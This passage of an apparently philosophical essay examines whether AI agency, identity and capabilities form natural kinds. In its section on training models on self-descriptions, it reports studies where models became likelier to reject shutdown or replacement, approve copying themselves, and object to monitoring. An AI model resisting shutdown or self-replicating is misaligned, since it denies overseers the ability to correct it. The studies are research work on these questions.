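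*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between the nearest neighbours in one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between pairs of vision models, and between pairs of language models, remained much more stable. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both models simply because there are few cars to choose from. With millions of items, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

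The lower score is still far above chance. The overlap also held steady when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew. Vision and language models therefore group items into similar broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. Six language models ordered the items within a category in closely similar ways, so the details were not simply noise.

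Koepke and colleagues also found that, on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average alignment for every model.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly restored the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, but 0.66 for detailed descriptions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened these descriptions to a tenth of their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test, which makes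 sense if the agreement concerns facts about visible things.

The overlap between vision and language models was just above 0.3 with informative captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. But Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 items, so their results do not answer the objection about fine detail. Together, these studies support convergence on broad categories and on which things are related, but they give little support to the stronger claim that vision and language models are approaching a single representation.

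Two networks could agree perfectly on which items are neighbours and still have different features or neurons. Rotating all of a network's activations changes their individual coordinates but leaves every item with the same neighbours. A score that ignores rotation therefore cannot show whether two networks divide up the same space in the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

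Philosophers raise a further difficulty called the disjunction problem. If every photograph of a dog in a collection also shows grass, an internal pattern that responds to these photographs might represent dogs, grass, or either one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on correlation cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and recommends studying how a model uses its representations in a task. In this example, a researcher could begin by showing both models photographs of dogs indoors and of lawns without dogs.

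### The world or the training data

If two models learn from the same data, they may converge on peculiarities of that data rather than on features of the world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why agreement between models trained on different data is better evidence that they reflect the world, and agreement across different types of data better still. But photographs and text from the internet are less independent than they seem, because people choose what to photograph and write about, and they tend to notice the same things. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, told the magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Many vision and language models also have similar architectures and training methods.

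Shared data could explain convergence even on an obvious convention. Any competent language model will represent the metre, because so many people write about it. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* observes that the metre is not a natural abstraction, since other societies have used cubits and yards, but that distance probably is. The definition of a natural latent does not distinguish the metre from distance if the observations are texts. A reader can tell from either half of a long engineering manual that it uses the metric system, and knowing this helps to explain why both halves use the same units. The metric system is a real pattern in what people write, but people chose it. Convergence among models that learn from human writing can therefore show that an abstraction exists in human culture without showing that it would exist in a world without people.

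One could test whether shared abstractions come from human convention by comparing abstractions people chose with ones they discovered. Constellations group stars by how they look from Earth, while spectral classes group them by temperature. Suppose models trained only on text and models trained only on telescope measurements both separated hot stars from cool ones, but only the text models grouped stars by constellation. The spectral classes would then have support that does not depend on human writing. The telescope measurements would have to be unlabelled, since a catalogue listing each star's constellation would reintroduce the convention. People would still have chosen the instruments, so using several kinds of telescope would make the comparison stronger.

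Brains are another comparison, because they are built differently from artificial networks and learn differently. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains are both approaching one representation of reality, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more similar to brains. However, language models learn from text that humans wrote, so they could resemble human brains for that reason instead. Similarities with the brains of animals that have no language would be harder to explain this way.

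The most direct test would use artificial worlds, because the researcher knows their structure. She could build a simulated world in which some variables are natural latents and others are just as common and easy to detect but fail one of the two conditions. She could then train networks with different architectures, sensors and goals, each on its own sample of experience. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that sufficiently general learners will represent the natural latents more consistently than the other variables. She could also change which variables are natural latents while keeping the architectures and data format the same. If the networks' shared abstractions changed accordingly, the world's structure would be the cause. If they stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the architecture or data format. She should run the same comparison on untrained networks to rule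 out agreement that exists before learning.

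## Agents

The argument from convergence compares learners with different goals. It assumes that we can tell which systems have goals, and where one learner ends and the next begins. This is usually easy with animals, since each dog is one agent. But people disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, and it is unclear how many agents there are when one language model takes part in a thousand conversations at once.

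### Four conditions and a thermostat

On the usual definition, an agent steers outcomes toward a goal through its own actions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system can meet this definition only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices that an observer makes beforehand. They take four conditions for agency largely from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each one requires a choice:

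1. An agent is an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs a causal model and has to choose its variables.
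3. An agent has goals. This excludes nothing by itself, since a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, any behaviour at all earns the maximum. The observer therefore needs a principle for setting trivial goals aside.
4. An agent adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of its goals. The observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

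Suppose that a thermostat turns a heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. Two observers could judge it differently:

| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The thermostat and its sensor | The thermostat and its sensor |
| Causal variables | Room temperature and switch position | The same two, and the engineer's choice of switching rule |
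| Goals that count | Any goal that helps to predict the switch | Only goals that the system can pursue in more than one way |
| Changes that count as adapting | Any change of output when the input changes | Only a change in the switching rule |
| Verdict | An agent | Not an agent |

The two observers agree about everything the thermostat does. If they knew tomorrow's weather, they would predict the same switch positions.

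### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary, but that does not follow from agency being relative to a frame, because velocity is relative too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither is her true velocity, but once we have named the frame we can't choose the answer, and at everyday speeds we can convert between the two by adding or subtracting the train's velocity. Some facts are also the same in every frame. The passenger approaches the dining car at 1 metre per second whether we measure from the train or the track.

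Agency is partly like this. The thermostat's switch responds to the temperature and its rule stays fixed in both frames, and each observer can work out why the other reached a different verdict. But there is no general formula for converting between frames of agency, and Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of frames to future work.

Some frames for agency are better than others, which counts against calling the choice between them arbitrary. Someone who attributes to a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, for example, can predict nothing new about it. Steadily moving frames in physics are different, because the laws of motion are the same in all of them and so none is better than another. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way to select frames for agency.

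The four choices also differ from one another. Choosing a boundary means choosing which thing to ask about. Apples weigh more with their basket than without it, but this doesn't make weight arbitrary. (Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality may be a special case, and rest their argument on the other conditions as well.) Deciding what counts as adapting is partly a decision about what a word means, just as two people can agree about everyone's height and still disagree about who is tall. The choice of causal variables is more interesting because an observer can get it wrong.

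### The intentional stance

Dennett offered a way to choose between frames by distinguishing three stances that people take when they predict what something will do. From the physical stance, they use the positions of its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they rely on what someone built it to do. From the intentional stance, they work out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them.

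Predicting a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips would take an impossible amount of calculation, and predicting it from the code would take a long time. Someone who knows some chess and assumes the program wants to win can predict at once that it will capture an undefended queen. This approach, called the intentional stance, adds nothing to the physics when the object is a falling rock. A thermostat is in between, because "It wants the room at 20 degrees" gives correct predictions, but the switching rule is nearly as short and more exact.

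For Dennett, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He argued that this predictability makes the beliefs and desires real patterns rather than fictions. Agency is then a matter of degree. It also depends somewhat on the predictor, since a being that could calculate the path of every atom would have less use for this method than we do.

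His account has trouble with accidents. Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Its position is what we would expect if it wanted to stop the water, yet nobody thinks it does. Laurent Orseau and colleagues try to define agents as systems whose behaviour compresses well when described in terms of a goal. Their definition has a similar problem because it depends only on what a system actually does, which in the rock's case is block the pipe.

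### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. The mouse's chances of getting it are

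setting off right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

setting off left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The test then has four steps:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Add a mechanism for each one, meaning the rule that produces it. The three mechanisms are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese.
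2. Change one mechanism at a time, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. It also starts going left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes it slip 75% of the time. Its way of choosing therefore responds to both mechanisms.
3. Break the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse's chances are the same wherever it ends up. It stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
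4. Restore that link and break the one between choice and position, so that the mouse's choice has no effect. It stops responding to the location of the cheese. It had therefore been responding because of what its choice would bring about, and the test classifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right agents under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent always makes the best available choice. Real mice and AI systems do not always do so, so the proof can guide experiments on them but does not guarantee that the procedure will find the right agents.

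The thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that when a program learns by trial and error and then stops learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not.

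Language models complicate this test. Their weights are fixed after training, but a user can tell them about a change, as one would tell a person. If a user tells a programming agent that two commands have swapped their effects, it may well use the other command from then on, and so seems to pass the test. One could object that the notice is just another input, and that the model's rule for turning inputs into outputs has not changed.

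*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a general version of this objection. Kenton's team never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A researcher can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the goal, the procedure will label an earlier step toward it as the goal.

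Some choices of variables are still wrong. Many learning systems have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of such a system and one agent in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, but they reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent and implies that the system isn't trying to affect its reward. It is trying to, in any ordinary sense, and an engineer who used the third description would misjudge how safe the system was. Since two of the descriptions can be correct while the third is mistaken, it is hard to maintain that the choice among them is arbitrary.

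### Whether agents form a kind

Even if we can identify agents, they may have little in common besides being agents. One argument that agency is not a natural kind draws on Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit held that a person's survival over time consists in other facts, mainly psychological connections such as memory and intention. Suppose surgeons could transplant each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both survivors remembered her life. On Parfit's view, once we know how each survivor is connected to her, there is no further fact about which of them she is.

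The same argument applies to agency. There are facts about how a system stores information, makes choices and acts on them, and "agent" is a convenient summary of these facts. The summary works well for people because the traits it covers occur together in people. It may mislead when applied to an unfamiliar system, because someone who hears that the system is an agent will expect it to have the other traits of human agents.

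In AI safety, the most disputed expectation about agents is that any capable one will come to maximise a single measure of value. The usual argument is that others can exploit an agent that does not. Suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a mediocre one, but has no preference between being a lawyer and being either kind of writer. She might swap a good writing career for law, then law for a mediocre writing career, and end up worse off by her own standards. But she can avoid this without ever ranking law against writing, by refusing any swap that isn't a definite improvement. So the threat of exploitation does not show that all agents must end up alike. One can describe her policy as maximising something, but almost any behaviour fits that description.

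Defenders of agency as a natural kind have two good replies. First, the argument against them relies on too strict a standard, because species would also fail if a natural kind had to have a sharp boundary and a single underlying property. Second, on a looser view associated with W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in a successful science, and agency is useful in biology and economics.

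The other reply is that selection produces agents. An animal that moves and senses its surroundings does better if it can steer toward food and away from danger, and training by reward favours similar behaviour in machines. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a "functional kind" made up of seven capacities that work together: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva can swim toward light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton explain that the capacities might evolve together because even the earliest agents had to solve problems of survival, and acting gave them feedback that could help them learn to act better.

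This is close to what Boyd requires of a natural kind, which is a cluster of properties and a mechanism that holds them together. The mechanism is weaker in AI because engineers can separate the seven capacities, while an animal has to supply them all itself. A navigation app, for example, plans routes, but its user chooses the destination. Planning well is therefore poor evidence that a machine has goals, although the same inference would usually be safe for an animal.

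The essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency with life. Living things share some general principles and physical limits but work in many different ways. The essay's author expects the same of agents, and doubts that there is one elegant theory of how agents with limited time and memory should act. A commenter replies that flaws in a theory usually mean someone will find a better one. Agents may have even less in common than organisms on Earth, which share DNA because they have common ancestors. Agents in general have no shared origin, though agents built on language models come closer to having one, since most of them learned from much the same human writing.

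The sociologists Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give to one another and sometimes to machines, not a property of an AI model. This status varies with the observer and the situation. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. They also warn that companies may call their products agents to shift blame when something goes wrong.

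Responsibility is partly a matter of social decision, since a legislature can decide who pays for the damage an AI system does. But disagreement about whether a system is an agent doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, because whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Calling a system an agent also doesn't excuse its maker. A dog is an agent, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone.

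### How many agents searched for the enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. CNN describes it in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) as resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. The figure of 950 is only one way to count. If we suppose that every copy ran the same model, there are several others:

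| What counts as one agent | Number in the search |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1 |
| A running copy with its own record of what it has done | About 950 |
| A persona, wherever it appears | 1, if every copy kept the same character |
| A persona within one running copy | At least 950 |
| The model, its tools and the software that coordinates the copies | 1 |

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, asks the same question about seventeen instances of Claude. It also describes an agent whose weights, instructions and conversation are gradually replaced until nothing of the original is left. A copy of an agent can include only its weights, its weights and instructions, or those plus everything the agent has done so far. If there are two complete copies, it is unclear which is the original.

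In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates for where a language model's mind would be, if it had one. They report three objections by the philosopher David Chalmers to locating it in the weights. First, the weights define an abstract mathematical function, which can exist without running anywhere. Second, they do not change during a conversation. Third, the same weights produce such different behaviour in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of it.

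The hardware is no better a candidate for the agent, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it uses. Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing except the written transcript connects one step of such a conversation to the next, and he calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion.

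Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections inside the model are much richer than the transcript. When a model produces a token, it draws on stored activations from every earlier position in the text. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers, the prediction at the 101st token uses

8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

such connections, because each layer has eight sets of them and there are 100 earlier positions. Each connection carries 128 numbers, which makes about eight million in all. Some of this information resembles an intention. In one experiment, Claude was writing a rhyme for "grab it", and the pattern for "rabbit" became active before it had begun the line.

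Chalmers favours a unit he calls a thread, which continues even if a company switches the conversation to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch starts a new mind, because the new model can't use the old one's stored activations and has to build its own from the transcript. The new model might, for example, complete the line about the carrot-eater with a different rhyme. But if the same model moves to another server, it can rebuild nearly identical activations.

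Personas are harder to classify as natural kinds or conventions. A persona is a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared the activations. In one model, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, while in another, it took 19. Citing this study, Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few regions of activation space, and that each region could correspond to one mind.

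Researchers tested how a persona persists, using a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies toward the assistant persona, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment was small and used only one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations and not only through the text.

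It also gives a reason not to treat a persona as a separate individual. If a model changes character during a conversation, the new character has access to everything the old one stored. People who knew Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain, said he was no longer Gage, but most of us would say that the same man had changed. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real problem for the persona view, though they do not think it decisive.

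Researchers can produce a persona by prompting a model, training it further or adding a direction to its activations. Cheng (2026), in *Persona Without Substrate*, questions whether these methods produce the same thing. In experiments on two smaller models, the directions that Cheng extracted with prompts did not align with the changes that further training produced. If this result holds more widely, "the evil persona" may refer to several different internal states.

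People can recognise a character without knowing how many individuals have it. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares Claude's manner to the guitarist David Gilmour's style. An experienced listener can hear that an unfamiliar solo is Gilmour-like even if someone else is playing it. Similarly, a human parody can sound like Claude, and Claude can follow an instruction to write like someone else. Loi proposes testing whether people can still recognise Claude's writing once its name and favourite phrases are removed. If they can, there is a real pattern, but the test would not show how many individuals have it.

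The largest unit is the working system, meaning the model and its scaffolding. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) also includes the text that tells the model what it is and what it is for. This unit is the most useful for finding out what an agent can do, since a model without a database could not have searched for enzymes. The causal test also supports this unit, because it assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent and so would count the 950 copies as one. But Kenton and colleagues regard this way of grouping decisions as a defect, because it also merges a person with a robot helping her.

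Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which to count language models and argue that the right one depends on the context. This seems right, as a dispute about the enzyme search shows. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. If Claude is its weights, and those weights had not changed, the same agent received the unpublished work and later announced the finding. If Claude is a running copy, the agents that did the search had no contact with the Copenhagen researchers.

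Neither count establishes whether the discovery was independent. That depends on whether information passed from the one conversation to the other searches. As Parfit argued about people, the connections matter here, and the number of individuals adds nothing further. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

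### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find an agent's boundary with statistics instead of choosing it. A Markov blanket, an idea from Judea Pearl's work on probability, is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If I is the inside, E the outside and B the blanket, then

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B)

Once we know the state of the Markov blanket, knowing the state of the inside doesn't help us predict the outside any better. (A natural latent has to meet the same condition for the two parts of a system.) A living cell's blanket might be its membrane. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, an agent is first of all something that maintains such a boundary over time.

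Having a Markov blanket isn't enough to make something an agent, because many things that aren't agents have one. In a row of dominoes where each sometimes fails to knock over the next, the fourth domino has a blanket. Once we know whether the third and fifth fell, learning about the others doesn't help us predict whether the fourth did. Supporters of active inference add that an agent has to maintain its blanket against disturbance, and that to do this it must observe its surroundings and learn about them. Sceptics doubt that maintaining a blanket requires observing and learning, since a bacterium in a perfectly uniform environment might lose all its machinery for sensing that environment and still repair itself and reproduce.

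A deeper objection is that a Markov blanket marks a boundary in someone's model and not in the world. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and opens an electrical contact. If we model the room, the strip and the contact as three variables, the strip is the blanket between the other two. If we leave out the strip, the contact depends directly on the room and there is no blanket between them. If we add a wire and a relay, there are several blankets, one inside another.

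The objection is correct that the choice of variables affects which Markov blankets we find. But once we have chosen the variables, measurements determine whether one of them separates the others. Adding the colour of the thermostat's case to the model, for example, would not make that colour a blanket. So blankets are not fictions, but finding one does not settle where an agent ends. In the enzyme search, if we hold the weights fixed, the text that enters and leaves each running copy separates that copy's activations from everything else, which gives about 950 blankets. The text that enters and leaves the whole group forms another, and there is no statistical reason to prefer the group's blanket or the individual ones as the boundaries of agents.

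### Training models on descriptions of themselves

Language models could be an interactive kind, one whose members change in response to how people classify them, because they learn from text and some of that text is about language models. A thermostat, by contrast, behaves the same whatever we call it. *The Artificial Self* argues that people's expectations of AI systems and the systems' expectations of themselves both help to shape the systems, and that an AI can draw its own boundary in many coherent ways.

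*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tests what happens when a model learns one of these boundaries. Hao and Ho trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and other versions learned that they were a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues also covered when such a self would end, but Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, a value or an intention.

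The models then faced hypothetical choices. The versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace the weights and delete every copy. Those that identified with a running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. In 14 of 20 cases, the trained versions became more willing to give up things they had not learned to identify with, so the training did not increase resistance in general.

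Training also changed how the models counted themselves:

| What the model learned that it is | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| One running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

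Versions that could exist in several places at once were also more likely to approve making copies of themselves, even when the copies had no use. They did so 42–53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The dialogues may also convey more than they state, because a model that learns "you end when these weights no longer exist" has already read much human writing in which people try to stay alive, and may simply continue that pattern. That would still be an effect of the description, and it would matter if a model acted on it.

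The evidence for an effect of the word "agent" is less direct. None of the five descriptions behind these results calls the model an agent, and a concentrated course of training is very different from scattered remarks in a large body of text. Chua and colleagues, in a study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, also used concentrated training. After they trained a model on 600 short answers containing first-person claims of consciousness, its outputs also included objections to monitoring and shutdown and statements of a desire for autonomy. Both studies show that a description can change a model's stated preferences, but not that researchers have already changed models by writing about them as agents.

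Training a model to identify with its copies can cause a real change in how it treats them, just as a rumour about a bank can cause a real run on it. Such an effect would not make agency a convention, but it would mean that developers can partly choose what an AI system treats as part of itself, and that two models with the same design could differ in this respect.

### How agents fare on the four tests

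Agency does better on the dependence test in some cases than in others. A dog counts as an agent under almost any reasonable definition, and a rolling rock under almost none. Whether a thermostat counts depends on the observer's definition, but the definition doesn't change the thermostat's behaviour, so two people who disagree about the word can still make the same predictions. The boundary between colloids and solutions is similarly vague, yet the two differ. The dependence is more serious for the causal test, where different choices of variables can yield one agent, two or none. Researchers can reduce this dependence by checking which choices lead to false predictions.

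The boundary test separates AI systems from animals most clearly. A dog's body, memories, character and interests all belong to the same animal, so it hardly matters which we use to count dogs. In an AI system, one set of weights can support many separate memories, and one character can appear in all of them or change within one, so the number of agents depends on what we count. Each candidate for the agent can still have a clear boundary. Simon's standard compares interactions inside a unit with interactions across its boundary, and the running copy meets it especially well. Within a conversation, millions of numbers pass from earlier positions to each new token, while separate conversations exchange nothing unless someone connects them.

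Whether a finding about one agent applies to another depends on what the two share. Someone who tests one running copy learns a good deal about other copies with the same weights and instructions, and less about the same weights under a different persona. Some structure recurs across models. In Lu's study, the main direction of variation runs from the helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and demons, and it ordered the roles in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Cheng's results are a reason for caution about the identity test, because a persona produced by prompting may have a different internal basis from one produced by further training, even when the two look the same.

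An AI agent's parts are also easier to separate than an animal's. A user can supply the goal, while a model makes the plan, a file stores the memory and other software carries out the actions. The whole still passes the first part of the decomposition test if knowing its goal helps predict something that is hard to see from a description of the parts, such as what it will do when its usual route is blocked. It often fails the second part, because there is more than one good way to divide the same activity among agents. For example, an ant colony finds a new path when something blocks its trail, and so does each ant. A biologist can study either the colony or an ant as an agent, but can't add them together to get the number of agents in the nest.

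## Capabilities

Defining a capability as what a model can reliably do leaves open how users may prompt the model, which tools it may use and how often it must succeed. It also leaves open whether "mathematical reasoning", for example, is one capability or several that tend to improve together.

### Succeeding when it tries

A sleeping pianist can still play the piano. Some philosophers explain this by saying that she would play if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this conditional analysis to AI. On their account, a model can do X if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

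The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule for picking each next token. The "if" clause takes the place of trying, but it doesn't require the model to have intentions or a will.

Simpler definitions of a capability fail. One correct answer is not enough, because a program that outputs random tokens will sometimes answer correctly. Nor does a wrong answer rule a capability out, since the model might succeed with a better prompt. Defining a capability as reliable success under some conditions would count some coincidences as capabilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test. GPT-4 had similarly memorised much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect. An older model, BERT, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another,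 largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the sentences had in common. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed.

To find out whether a model is trying to add, a researcher can vary the question. Suppose the model answers "57" when she asks for 23 + 34. If she changes 23 to 24, the answer should change. If she writes "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, it should stay the same. A model that is following an instruction to say "57" whatever the question will give the right answer to the original sum, but it will fail the first check. (She has to choose the change with some care. A model that adds perfectly will also answer "57" to 24 + 33.)

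Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that these checks do not always work. In translation, almost any change to the wording matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The checks also cannot distinguish capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. For example, a real understanding of language and a sufficiently good grasp of word statistics might do so. For such cases, they suggest examining the model's internal workings.

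Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards every output on which the model was not trying and then calculates how often it succeeded on the rest. In practice, this can hide failures. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 sums right and gives erratic answers to the other 60, which change with the wording of the question. The erratic answers look like non-attempts, and without them the model has a perfect record, although most people would say it is bad at addition. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but someone still has to decide what range is too narrow.

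Conditional analyses also face an old objection. Suppose developers trained a model so well that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. The model would seem to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can avoid counting such a model as capable by requiring a reasonable probability that it produces an output that counts as an attempt. Actual safety training falls well short of the imagined case, since adversarial prompts or a little further training often bring the unwanted behaviour back. This suggests that the training mainly changed how often the model tries.

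### Prompts, tools and the reliability demanded

We have to say what a model is before asking what it can do. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the mathematical function that its weights define and treat everything else as part of the test conditions, a choice they call largely conventional. As a rule of thumb, they let anything evaluators hold fixed in every test count as part of the model.

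Whether a capability is present can depend on whether it is attributed to the weights or to the whole system. Weights that cannot multiply long numbers may belong to a system that can, because the system includes a calculator. Conversely, if a filter blocked every dangerous reply, the weights could still produce such replies but the finished product could not. These statements do not conflict, because they describe different things. But a regulator needs to know whether a company is describing the weights or the product, because someone who steals the weights can run them without the filter.

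Prompts affect performance in at least two ways. Worked examples help get a model to attempt the intended task, and asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it does. The best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another, so Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each of them rather than identical ones. Their definition also makes it much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because researchers need only one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds to show that it has the capability, but would have to rule out every prompt they have not tried to show that it doesn't.

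Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that even the answer format can change which model scores higher. They gave models puzzles that require completing a grid of symbols. When the models chose from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 (without step-by-step reasoning) solved 56% and GPT-5 solved 54%. When the models had to write the missing entry themselves, Claude solved 38.5% of the same puzzles and GPT-5 solved 60.5%.

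A model's score can also vary between identical runs. In one of these tests, the model searches for tokens hidden in a set of boxes and should avoid boxes it has already ruled out. On the easier picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Whether it "can" do the task depends on how much reliability we demand. An airline might find a success rate of 99% far too low, whereas a programmer who can check each answer and try again may be happy with 40%. For dangerous capabilities, the threshold may be lower still. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting them.

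### The dispute over sudden emergence

The way researchers score an answer also matters, as a dispute that began in 2022 showed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) recounts its main steps. Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some capabilities were "emergent", meaning that small models lacked them and larger ones acquired them suddenly. On a test of modular (clock-like) arithmetic, accuracy stayed low until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations, then began to climb steeply. Deep Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a dangerous capability, such as deception, would be hard to govern if it appeared this unexpectedly.

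In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that capabilities could seem to appear suddenly because of the metric used to measure them. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each token is right | Average tokens right out of five | Whole five-token answer right | Whole twenty-token answer right |
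|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% | 36% |

A model that already gets half its tokens right and keeps improving will, if scored only on complete answers, fail almost every time at first and usually succeed later. With longer answers, the success rate rises later and more steeply.

The steep curve and the smooth one are both facts about the model, and which one matters depends on people's purposes. A locksmith, for example, has good reason to count only complete codes, because four correct characters out of five will not open a safe. But a jump that disappears under another reasonable metric is poor evidence that something new has formed inside the model. Something new could still have formed even if the curve is smooth, since a new mechanism could take over gradually.

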